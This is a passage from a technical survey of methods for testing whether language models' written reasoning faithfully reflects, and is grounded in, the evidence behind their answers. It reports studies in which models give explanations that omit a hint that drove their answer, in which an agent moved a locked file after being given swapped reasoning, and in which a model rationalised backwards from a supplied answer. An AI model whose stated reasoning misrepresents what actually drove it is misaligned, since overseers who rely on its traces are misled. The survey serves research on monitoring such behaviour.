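| Qwen3-VL-235B, instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The recovery after a user's request shows that the models could use the new image, but they didn't when the prompt to look came from their own text. Doubling the smaller thinking model's attention to the image also raised its accuracy after the swap from 36.6% to 54.8%.

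Shi and colleagues describe thinking models as nearly three times as vulnerable as instruct models. This holds for the larger Qwen3-VL models, but the ratio ranges from about 1.6 to 2.7 across the six direct comparisons. Thinking models may be more vulnerable partly because their traces are longer. The largest thinking model became more accurate as the researchers kept less of its trace.

The scores count only correct answers about the new image. A wrong answer could come from the old trace or from a new mistake, so the drop in score doesn't directly measure how much the model follows that trace. The swap also never happens in ordinary use, so a model has no particular reason to check for one. But if a model writes that it is checking the figure and then misses a relevant change, readers shouldn't take that statement as evidence that it checked.

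These models could keep reasoning after the swap, whereas Qwen3-14B had almost no room to check its trace against the text, so a lack of room can't fully explain failed checks, at least with images. The user request that worked also came after the old reasoning, while the instruction that failed with Qwen3-14B came before it. Perhaps a request to check works better when it comes last in the model's input.

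### Swapping the reasoning of an agent

For an agent that uses tools, the evidence includes what its tools returned. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, proposes keeping that evidence fixed while editing the reasoning. It compares the probability that the evidence supports the final answer with the original reasoning, with edited reasoning and with no reasoning. This measures whether the written steps help an agent reach a supported answer. It doesn't measure evidence-following, because the original and edited reasoning could both lead to supported answers.

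Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a full crossed test on agents in a small file system. Each agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. They made two copies of an agent's history that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning between the two copies.

Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file with the reasoning it had written for the locked version, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning it had written for the unlocked version. It moved the file in only 45 pairs when the file really was unlocked, so the action depended almost entirely on the reasoning, even though the history showed that the file was locked. This fits the low rates of evidence-following under continuation, where the model also acted immediately after its thinking block.

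Mouseli and Moayedi also tried a smaller edit, changing only the trace's explicit statements about the lock. Across both models they tested, only one pair showed a change in whether the agent moved the file. In one edited trace, the file's status became "unlocked", but the plan not to touch it remained, and the agent followed the plan.

Agents may behave differently when they can gather more evidence. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* replaced one important tool result with a false one in successful runs on HotpotQA and let the agent continue with accurate tools. In 87.5% of the judged runs, the agent still reached the correct answer, usually without mentioning the problem. The agents could look things up again, so this doesn't show how they would have weighed the false result against a fixed set of documents.

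Results also differ between robot models. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions (2026)* tested a model that reads an instruction, writes out its reasoning and then controls a simulated robot. When the instruction named the wrong object, inserting correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. When the instruction was correct, putting the wrong object into the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. But *When Reasoning Helps Action (2026)* found no dependence on the reasoning in another robot model, DeepThinkVLA, which succeeded in 89.0% of attempts with correct reasoning, 90.0% with gibberish and 91.0% with none. The experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points, but it should have detected one as large as the first model's.

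## Measuring dependence inside the model

A crossed test gives the model a trace and evidence that disagree and shows which one the answer follows, but such disagreements are rare in ordinary use. Some researchers instead leave the text unchanged and alter or measure the model's internal computation. This normally requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can do it only with open models.

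The methods use attention, parameters and gradients. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that store what the model has learned. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity, such as the model's confidence in an answer, changes when another changes slightly.

### Hiding the prompt or the trace

Jia and colleagues, who defined sufficiency, completeness and necessity, use attention masks to measure the last two. A mask stops some tokens from drawing on others but leaves all the text in place. One mask hides the prompt P from the answer A, so the answer can draw only on the trace C. Another hides the trace and leaves the prompt visible. They then compare the masked model's probabilities for possible answers with its normal ones:

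KL-DE = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D_KL is the same divergence as before, and DE stands for direct effect. A high KL-DE means the answer depends directly on the prompt, which violates completeness. A high KL-Nec means hiding the trace changes the answer, as necessity requires.

Suppose the model normally gives "Norway" a probability of 99% and "Sweden" 1%. If hiding the prompt lowers "Norway" to 98%, KL-DE is about 0.003, and the answer barely depends on the direct path. If "Norway" falls to 50%, KL-DE is about 0.64.

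The first mask hides less than the notation p(A | C) implies. The model processed the trace with the prompt in view, so its internal states for the trace tokens can still contain information from the documents. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a similar mask, which it uses to make models rely on their traces. Deleting the prompt removes that information too, but it gave lower accuracy than masking in the paper's experiments.

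The leftover information may not matter much in practice. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 35.8% of easy science questions when given the same trace with a different question, but on only 1.8% when the question was masked. The mask left the answer options visible, which can matter. On yes/no questions from StrategyQA, where the statement to be judged stayed visible, the share of changed answers rose from 38.2% to 48.0% under the full method, which also retrains the model.

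### Gradient shares

Jia and colleagues also measure how sensitive the answer is to each token. Let L_A be the answer loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident in its answer, and let e_t be the embedding of token t. Then

g_t = ‖ ∂L_A / ∂e_t ‖

Grad-DE = (sum of g_t over the prompt) / (sum over prompt, trace and answer)

Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the trace) / (sum over prompt, trace and answer)

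A faithful trace should have a low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec. These two scores aren't independent, because they and the answer's own share add up to 1. They may also depend on the trace's length, since a longer trace contributes more terms to the sum. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, which may differ from the effect of replacing one word with another, such as "Norway" with "Sweden".

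Grad-DE doesn't isolate the direct path either. The program masks nothing when it computes Grad-DE, so the measure also includes influence that passes from the prompt through the internal states of the trace.

Both the masks and the gradients keep the words of the trace fixed, so they can help measure the direct path and the link from trace to answer, but not grounding.

### Two models and a hint

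To check these measures, Jia and colleagues added hints to GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and kept the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Four frontier models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4% of traces from Qwen3-8B counted as faithful, compared with 54.3% from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B.

Both gradient shares ranked the two models in the same order as the judges. So did the sufficiency measure, which is the uncertainty of a separate model predicting the answer from the trace. KL-Nec ranked the two models in the opposite order, and the difference was statistically significant.

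The choice of questions may be part of the problem, because the hint always pointed to the answer the model gave. When the trace is hidden, the model can still take that answer from the hint, so KL-Nec can be low even if the model followed the trace when it was visible. A low value is therefore hard to interpret, but this doesn't explain why the order reversed.

The successes are also weak evidence. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would rank them correctly half the time. A significant difference shows that a measure separates these two models, but they differ in many ways besides faithfulness.

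A second experiment is more convincing because all the versions it compared started from the same model and the check involved an actual edit. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with a hinted answer that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. The researchers then changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace and compared the effects on the answer. As ordinary training went on, changing the hint in the prompt had a growing effect. This didn't happen under most of the training methods they had designed to discourage the direct path, and the gradient shares also favoured those methods.

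### When the model is nearly certain

KL-DE becomes unreliable when the answer's entropy is low, meaning the model is almost sure of its answer. Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE depended strongly on this entropy in a model trained to repair code, but not in a consistent direction.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose seeing the prompt multiplies the odds of "Norway" by about seven. If the trace alone gives "Norway" 50%, the prompt raises it to 88%, and KL-DE is 0.33. If the trace alone gives it 99.3%, the prompt raises it to 99.9%, and KL-DE is only 0.004. The prompt has the same effect on the odds in both cases, but KL-DE is about 80 times smaller in the second.

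KL-DE can also be misleadingly large. If the model is certain of "Norway" with the prompt but gives it a probability of 1% without the prompt, KL-DE is 4.6. If that probability is 0.01% instead, KL-DE is 9.2, although the masked model would almost never answer "Norway" in either case.

Gradient shares varied more smoothly with entropy, probably because certainty shrinks the gradients for the prompt and the trace by similar factors, which cancel out in a ratio. Jia and colleagues therefore use gradient shares as their main measures. They describe all of their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

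### Masking a single document

Since the prompt contains more than the documents, a high KL-DE doesn't show that the answer used the evidence. A tester could instead hide only document 2 from the answer:

KL-DE(d) = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P with document d hidden from A, C) )

This requires a record of where each document starts and ends in the prompt, and one extra run per document. Masking selected regions is already practical for large models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used such masks on Qwen3-235B to study why meaningless filler tokens help it multiply. When the masks blocked the last stretch of filler from using any earlier text, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points and the filler still helped. Blocking one route may therefore have little effect if information can take another.

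Documents create the same problem. If the question comes after document 2, the model processes the question with access to that document, so the answer can get "Norway" from the question's internal states. Preventing this requires hiding document 2 from every later token in the prompt. If the document is also hidden from the trace, the result is almost the same as deleting it.

To test grounding, the tester would have to hide the document from the trace instead of the answer. For step i, a suitable measure would be

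G(d, i) = Σₜ D_KL( p(next token | P, earlier text) ‖ p(next token | P with d hidden, earlier text) )

where the sum runs over the tokens of the step. If hiding document 2 makes "Norway" much less likely in the second step, that step depends on document 2. The tester should hide the document from all the earlier steps too, and score the first mention of Norway, since later mentions could copy it.

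A small value would be as hard to interpret as a deletion that has no effect, since the model's memory or a second copy of the fact could explain either. A system called EVICT masks the passage a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer stays the same. Yuan and colleagues point out that when the document contains a second copy of the fact, EVICT can withhold a correct answer that was based on the evidence.

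### Tracing influence through intermediate text

Attribution methods estimate how much each earlier token contributed to a later one. Such a method might identify the trace's conclusion but miss document 2 if it is applied only to the answer "Norway". To address this, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds a graph that also includes the influence of generated tokens on one another. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does something similar for models that take images, adding up contributions over paths of every length.

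*Tokengeist* (2026) tested attribution in long conversations with agents, where a reply often builds on earlier replies. Across four open models, attribution in a single pass found 11% to 38% of the original sources. Tracing each reply back to what it was based on, then tracing that back in turn, found 82% to 94%.

These methods estimate how much the evidence influences the trace and how much the trace influences the answer. But they do so without changing the evidence, and an error in the first estimate carries over to the second.

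### Comparing support with dependence

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the steps that logically support a conclusion with the steps that influence the model's predictions. They first have a language model draw a graph of the trace by picking, for each step aᵢ, a minimal set of earlier steps, σ(aᵢ), from which it follows given the task input q. In the pump trace, the conclusion follows from the first two steps.

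They then compute the model's predictions for each step with different parts of the earlier reasoning in its context:

D₁,ᵢ = Σₜ D_KL( p(· | q, all earlier steps) ‖ p(· | q, σ(aᵢ)) )

D₂,ᵢ = Σₜ D_KL( p(· | q, σ(aᵢ)) ‖ p(· | q) )

The sums run over the tokens of the step, and every distribution also depends on the tokens already written in that step. D₁ measures dependence on steps outside the logical support, and D₂ measures dependence on the support. Both are computed the same way for the final answer. Unfaithfulness is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂), for one step or for the whole trace.

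The second dimension is efficiency. A trace is inefficient to the extent that its total dependence, D₁ + D₂, belongs to steps that don't lead to the answer. Removing those steps changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset.

Liu and colleagues tested the unfaithfulness score by giving Qwen3-30B private notes and telling it not to reveal them. One note contained the model's own earlier answer, attributed to an expert. Another outlined its earlier reasoning. The table shows unfaithfulness as a percentage.

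| Dataset | Part scored | No note | Private answer | Private outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.7 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.9 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Whole trace | 19.7 | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.5 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Whole trace | 26.0 | 24.2 | 32.8 |

As Liu and colleagues had predicted, the private answer raised the score for the answer, and the outline raised the score for the whole trace. Most of the changes were small, though, and it's unclear how much the model used a note that repeated an answer it had already reached without help.

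Unfaithful answers also tended to be uncertain, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. The low-entropy problem could explain part of this. If the model is nearly certain of the answer with or without the extra steps, D₁ is close to zero regardless of what the model relied on.

### Evidence held constant

For grounding, the main limitation is in the formulas. Adding up all the terms gives, on average over possible traces, a total of

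D = Σᵢ I(Aᵢ ; A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁ | q) + I(Y ; A₁, …, Aₙ | q)

where I is mutual information, the Aᵢ are the steps and Y is the answer. Every term is conditioned on q. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, q includes all the Wikipedia paragraphs as well as the question, so the documents are present on both sides of every comparison. The score measures how steps depend on one another, with the evidence held constant. A model that reads document 2 and a model that remembers where Halden is could get the same score. The private notes are also part of q, so they can affect the score only indirectly, for instance by making the answer easier to predict without any steps.

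The score can penalize a step taken from a document. The instructions for drawing the graph allow such a step to have no supporting steps, in which case D₂ is zero by definition. If earlier steps then have any influence on the step's wording, its unfaithfulness is 100%. This may partly explain why whole traces scored worse on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on mathematics.

A version that tests grounding would take the documents out of q and make them nodes in the graph. The tester could then compare predictions for each step with and without a given document. The current instructions forbid document nodes.

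### Unlearning a step

When a researcher deletes a fact from a trace, the model may restore it from memory. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove the fact from the model's parameters instead. They briefly train the model to make the content words of one sentence in the trace less likely, changing only layers thought to store facts. They then ask the question again, with no trace. If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, they count the whole trace as faithful.

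They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using only questions that a model answered the same way with and without a trace. Depending on the model and dataset, unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of traces, and inserting a mistake into the trace changed the answer for 16% to 65%. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that step edits often understate how much a model relies on the information in its steps.

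Unlearning can also have side effects. With Llama-3-8B on the ARC-Challenge science questions, unlearning a sentence changed 1.7% of answers to other questions in the dataset. A trace has about eight sentences, so if side effects were independent, they alone would change about 13% of answers. The observed rate was 39.6%, so side effects probably don't explain most of the changes. The evidence is weaker for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where the same calculation gives 14% and the observed rate was 22%.

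Tutek and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound on faithfulness, because unlearning can fail and a model may have several ways to reach an answer. Unlearning reduced the probability of the targeted sentences by only 19% to 72% on average, so it weakens a memory without erasing it.

This method tests how memory influences the answer, a link that the earlier diagram leaves out. The questions came without documents, and the model wrote no trace before its new answer, so the results don't measure grounding or the effect of the written steps. But the method could make an evidence edit easier to interpret. If a model that has unlearned that Halden is in Norway writes "Norway" with document 2 but not without it, the document is the likely source.

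### Comparing the causes of an answer and its explanation

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, test whether the same internal activations lead to an answer and to its explanation. Their method, activation patching, uses three kinds of run:

1. The model processes the original input, and the researchers store its activations.
2. They replace a few key words so that a different answer becomes correct, and run the model again.
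3. They repeat the second run with one stored activation put back, and measure how much of the original output's probability returns.

Doing this for every token and layer gives one table of causal effects for the answer and another for the explanation. Their Causal Faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the effects have the same pattern. The table below shows scores for three sizes of Gemma-2 on 100 examples per task.

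| Task | Version | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | Pretrained | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Commonsense questions | Chat | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Whether one sentence entails another | Pretrained | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Whether one sentence entails another | Chat | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Spotting an illogical statement | Pretrained | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Spotting an illogical statement | Chat | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

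Chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions, scored higher than pretrained models in all nine comparisons. Yeo and colleagues conclude that this training makes explanations more faithful. However, the pretrained models' prompts also included three worked examples, while the chat models' prompts had none.

This method changes both the input and the computation, whereas the forecaster probe only read activations. It therefore comes closer than the masks or the graph to testing how evidence shapes what a model writes. But the model wrote each explanation after its answer, so the explanation can't have produced that answer, and the score doesn't measure how a trace affects the answer.

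Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the effects. If a passage strongly influenced the answer but barely influenced the explanation, the score could still be close to 1. The method would also take a lot of computation on long documents, because it needs a separate run for every token in every layer. A 1,000-token document and a 40-layer model would require 40,000 runs.

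## Checking the tests against models whose reasons are known

A test of faithfulness or grounding is only useful if its score is higher when the property is present. Checking this requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what a model relied on, which is hard to get. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and that every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. Comparing the proxies doesn't help much, since they often disagree on the same data.

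Some substitutes for ground truth are circular. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the word that most influences a prediction as the correct explanation. This standard may be good enough for training, but if researchers find that word by editing the input, any test that also edits the input will agree with it almost automatically.

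A better approach is to train a model to choose for known reasons. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using set weights for their attributes. When asked, the models reported weights that correlated with the true ones at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the tuned models weren't just guessing which weights would be sensible. Most checks of faithfulness tests use methods that take less work, such as hints, human labels or facts placed in the prompt.

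### Hints as known reasons

Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) state their conclusion in their title, *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*. Their benchmark, Bona Fide, is described by Pan and Pan (2026) in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* as getting its ground truth from cases in which a model either answers correctly outright or follows a wrong hint. A model would seldom reach the hinted wrong answer by itself, so if it gives that answer after seeing the hint, the hint is the likely reason.

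*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) reports that perturbation metrics had AUROCs below 0.5 against this ground truth. AUROC is another name for AUC, and a value below 0.5 means that the metrics tended to rank unfaithful traces above faithful ones. Flipping a coin would have been a better way to choose between traces than using these scores.

Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal with human labels. They used *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which people judged whether individual traces were faithful, and examined a metric based on deleting steps:

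score = (1/T) Σᵢ | P(answer | trace) − P(answer | trace without step i) |

where T is the number of steps. A high score is supposed to indicate a faithful trace. On 633 traces from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the metric had an AUROC of 0.349, which means it put about 65% of pairs in the wrong order.

| Human judgment of the trace | Average step-deletion score |
|---|---|
| Faithful, correct answer | 0.230 |
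| Faithful, wrong answer | 0.371 |
| Unfaithful, wrong answer | 0.397 |
| Unfaithful, correct answer | 0.405 |

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while one that wrote a justification for an answer it was given can't. The same recovery problem put the invented models G and U in the wrong order. The table fits this explanation, since the reversal is strong among correct answers (AUROC 0.333) and disappears among wrong ones (0.470, indistinguishable from chance).

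Other step edits do somewhat better. On the benchmark's logic questions, the results of inserting mistakes agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 to 0.30 across four models. Kappa ranged from −0.08 to 0.15 for deleting steps and from −0.15 to 0.13 for cutting the trace short. Random guesses scored from −0.15 to 0.02, so much of this agreement could be due to chance.

### How far to trust the labels

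Human labels aren't quite ground truth either, because the annotators couldn't see the model's computation. They probably knew whether each answer was correct, and 69% of the traces they called unfaithful had wrong answers. Labeling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696, higher than any automatic metric. Only a language model judge did better, at 0.782, perhaps partly because it read the same text as the annotators and flagged the same features.

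To get around this, Angdembay and colleagues also took problems that a model had got wrong, asked them again with a hint toward the right answer, and kept the traces in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with traces from problems the model had solved unaided. Step deletion again ranked the two groups backwards, with AUROCs of 0.389 and 0.251 for the two models.

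This confirmation is weaker than it looks. When Angdembay and colleagues reran the hinted problems without the hint, the model solved 59% of them, so it may often have reached the right answer without using the hint even when it was given one. The unaided traces also come from easier problems, where a model can more readily replace a missing step. They acknowledge both points. Wrong hints avoid the first problem but may not avoid the second, because models may also follow wrong hints more often on hard questions.

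Telling a model to justify a given answer is an even easier way to produce unfaithful traces, but these seem to be a poor substitute for naturally occurring ones. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations to recognize these artificial traces. The probes worked well on traces of the same kind but did no better than chance on traces that people had labelled. A probe trained on the hinted traces transferred for one of the two models, but only to wrong answers (average AUROC 0.616). So a test can do very well on artificial cases and still fail to detect naturally occurring unfaithful reasoning.

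### One fact, two explanations

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, control the explanation instead. They give a model a false fact and score two explanations that lead to the same answer. For example, they tell the model that Rihanna is a researcher and ask whether she is a singer. "No, Rihanna is a researcher" counts as faithful and "No, Rihanna is a lawyer" as unfaithful. For a model told that she is a lawyer, the labels are reversed.

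A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score, with ties counting as half:

D = (1/|Z|) Σ d, where d is 1 for the right order, ½ for a tie and 0 for the wrong order

Z is the set of pairs, and a random metric has a D of 0.5. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B first, then Gemma-2-9B. The CC-SHAP metric compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation.

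| Metric | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the trace with filler | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Cut the trace short | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Insert a mistake | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrase | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |

The table omits a fourth task, analogies about capital cities, because the edits there mostly failed. The models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability in fewer than half of the pairs, perhaps because they had learned the real capitals too well.

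Zaman and Srivastava conclude that filler works best overall. In an earlier version of the paper, they counted ties as failures and concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat a random baseline. The tie rule matters most for metrics that only record whether the answer changed, because two explanations for the same answer often get the same result.

### What the filler result measures

In the main experiments, the false fact is a line in the prompt, so it is evidence in the sense used here. Suppose document 2 places the Halden plant in Norway and the question is whether the pump is Danish. The two traces would be "No, the plant is in Norway" and "No, the plant is in Sweden", and a good metric should prefer the one that matches the document. The filler score can pass this test without measuring grounding, even though the test appears to require it.

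The score for a trace is the model's confidence in its answer after reading the trace, minus its confidence after reading filler. If the filler is the same for both traces, it cancels out of the comparison:

score(Norway) − score(Sweden) = P("No" | Norway trace) − P("No" | Sweden trace)

So the trace that leaves the model more confident gets the better score. A trace that contradicts document 2 could easily leave the model less confident, regardless of what it would have relied on when writing its own, so the score is closer to a measure of support. In the main results, the cancellation is only approximate because longer explanations were given longer filler. When Zaman and Srivastava made the cancellation exact by using the same short filler for every explanation, diagnosticity improved or stayed about the same.

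The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, to make sure each one mentioned the edited fact. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote its own, the filler metric fell from 0.83 to 0.49 on fact-checking, from 0.63 to 0.53 on counting and from 0.68 to 0.51 on multi-step questions. Paraphrasing, previously one of the weakest metrics, now ranked first. Zaman and Srivastava report that the differences between the two kinds of explanation aren't statistically significant when averaged over tasks. But with 1,000 counting questions and 200 multi-step ones, drops of this size on the individual tasks are unlikely to be due to chance. The scores may have fallen because the labels were no longer right, since the model's own explanations often left out the edited fact, at least for counting and analogies. The metric may also work only on tidy explanations.

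### Comparing the two constructions

Bona Fide infers the reason from what the model did, assuming that a model that gives the hinted answer got it from the hint. Causal diagnosticity supplies the reason in advance and assumes that the model adopted it. It also assumes that a sentence stating the adopted fact faithfully explains the answer, although "No" might have come from somewhere else. Similarly, Nakamura's proofs for logic puzzles show what a step needs, which may not be what the model used.

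Both constructions give reason not to take a step-edit score at face value, but one produced below-chance results, while in the other a metric scored well above chance on some tasks. Part of the difference probably comes from what they compare. Causal diagnosticity compares two texts for the same model and question, so the difficulty of the question is the same for both. Comparisons between different questions are also affected by difficulty and correctness, which can push a step-edit score in the wrong direction.

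We can learn little about evidence edits from either result. Causal diagnosticity can't test them because it scores fixed explanations, and an evidence edit requires the model to write a new one.

### Leaving out the wrong answers

Ground truth also has to cover the right population. Many step-edit experiments, including those by Ye and colleagues, Jia and Mu, and von Recum and colleagues, keep only traces that reached the correct answer. Pan and Pan work out what this does to a faithfulness score. Let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit, and C be 1 if the original answer was correct. The score among correct answers then exceeds the score among all answers by

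Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Suppose a model answers 80% of cases correctly, and responds properly to edits in 70% of those cases and 40% of the rest. It responds properly in 64% of all cases, but an experiment restricted to correct answers would give 70%.

Pan and Pan measured this gap on arithmetic problems, where a program can compute the right answer after any edit. With GLM-5.3 and 1,000 problems, keeping only correct answers raised the score by 7.4 percentage points, and the gap was positive in all four model runs. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of the gap with GLM-5.3. A gap of this size won't overturn most conclusions, but it could change the ranking of two models with similar scores and different accuracy.

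### Is an omitted hint a failure?

It is also hard to decide what a test should count as unfaithful. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Later tests put a suggested answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%, though another study with different hints reported 59% for DeepSeek-R1.

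Barez and colleagues, who review these results, count such traces as unfaithful because they think a faithful explanation must be complete, meaning that it reports every factor critical to the answer, though not every internal computation. By this standard, a trace that argues for option B without mentioning the hint that led to B is misleading, even if the argument is sensible. They are more lenient when a trace omits a shortcut, such as remembering part of a sum, and call that trace lossy rather than false.

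Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so an omission may only mean that the trace is incomplete. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where roughly 80% or more of the traces that followed a hint didn't acknowledge it. Then they ran their "..." test on traces that didn't acknowledge the hint. The table shows how often the answer changed for two larger models, with the hint given as a professor's opinion, as a line of metadata, or as black squares marking the suggested option.

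| Hint | Llama-3.3-70B, science | Llama-3.3-70B, general | Qwen3-32B, science | Qwen3-32B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 15 of 120 | 2 of 73 | 31 of 55 | 13 of 110 |
| Metadata | 1 of 471 | 0 of 188 | 36 of 146 | 0 of 160 |
| Black squares | 3 of 6 | 11 of 32 | 47 of 65 | 24 of 51 |

So the reply holds for some hints and models but hardly at all for others. But the low numbers for metadata don't prove that the trace was useless, because the model can still take the answer from the hint, as with Jia and colleagues' masking measure.

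### More attempts, more mentions

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question. If *c* of *n* traces that follow the hint mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen traces does is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces out of *n*. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 with 16 traces. They take the rise as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

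This seems like weak evidence. In single runs, the same model mentioned the professor in 17% to 20% of cases. If each trace independently had that chance, at least one of 16 traces would mention the professor about 95% of the time. Repeated sampling from a low rate would therefore produce roughly the same rise, and a user normally sees only one trace. Zaman and Srivastava argue that luck would make the curves rise for every type of hint, whereas the curves for metadata and black squares stay almost flat. But Gemma mentioned the metadata in only 10 of 2,282 single runs on one dataset, and at that rate at least one of 16 traces would mention it only 7% of the time.

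The judge that looked for mentions was also poor at individual cases. It found only 31% of the traces that people said acknowledged the hint, and people agreed with only 36% of the ones it flagged. These errors nearly cancel in the total, since the figures imply that people counted about 16 acknowledgments in 100 traces and the judge 14. The main findings also held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only traces with no hint words.

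### Influence through the trace

Their best argument comes from a test that crosses prompts and traces. Like Paul and colleagues, they separate direct and indirect effects, but they measure the probability of the hinted answer instead of accuracy. To find the direct effect, they add the hint to the prompt and keep the original trace. To find the indirect effect, they take the trace the model wrote with the hint and put it after a prompt without the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata and the indirect effect for black squares.

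This shows that such traces affect the answer, but not that they accurately state the model's reasons. A model could pick option B from the hint, write an argument for B and then be influenced by that argument when it answers. The indirect effect would be large, even though the trace misstated why the model favoured B. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model was told that the answer to a trigonometry problem was 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would produce it.

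The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. An omitted hint is good evidence that a trace can't be used as a full list of influences.

### A document that goes unmentioned

The same distinction applies to evidence. Suppose the pump prompt also contains a sales brochure that calls the pump "proudly Norwegian". The trace cites only documents 1 and 2, but the model is less sure of "Norway" when the brochure is missing. Invented probabilities show how a crossed test would divide the effect:

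| | Trace written without the brochure | Trace written with the brochure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the brochure | 60% | 90% |
| Prompt with the brochure | 65% | 95% |

The direct effect is 5 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30, so the brochure affected the answer mostly by changing what the model wrote. It may have led the model to omit a sentence questioning which Halden document 2 refers to. A hint test would correctly fail this trace, and a test of whether the answer depends on the trace would correctly pass it.

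The trace is grounded in the evidence, including the brochure, which it doesn't name. That omission is still a fault for someone checking sources, because the brochure may be much less reliable than the documents the trace cites. It would be worse if the trace attributed a point from the brochure to document 2, because that would be false as well as incomplete. A single faithfulness score would not distinguish these cases, and the silent influence that Sarfati and colleagues looked for in their forecaster could include any of them.

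### What a validation of a grounding test would need

None of these studies validates a test of whether a model's written reasoning rests on particular documents. Validating one would need models whose reliance on those documents is known. The most reliable way to get a model that relies on a document is to put an invented fact in that document alone, so that the model can't know the fact from memory. To get a model that relies on memory instead, developers could train the fact into it and then supply a document that agrees. They would also have to make sure that the model ignores the document, without using the test being validated. Fine-tuning can set how much weight a model gives to different attributes, so it might also be able to make a model prefer one source over another.

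The cases should differ in one causal link at a time. A suitable set might look like this:

| How the model works | Evidence → trace | Trace → answer | Direct path |
|---|---|---|---|
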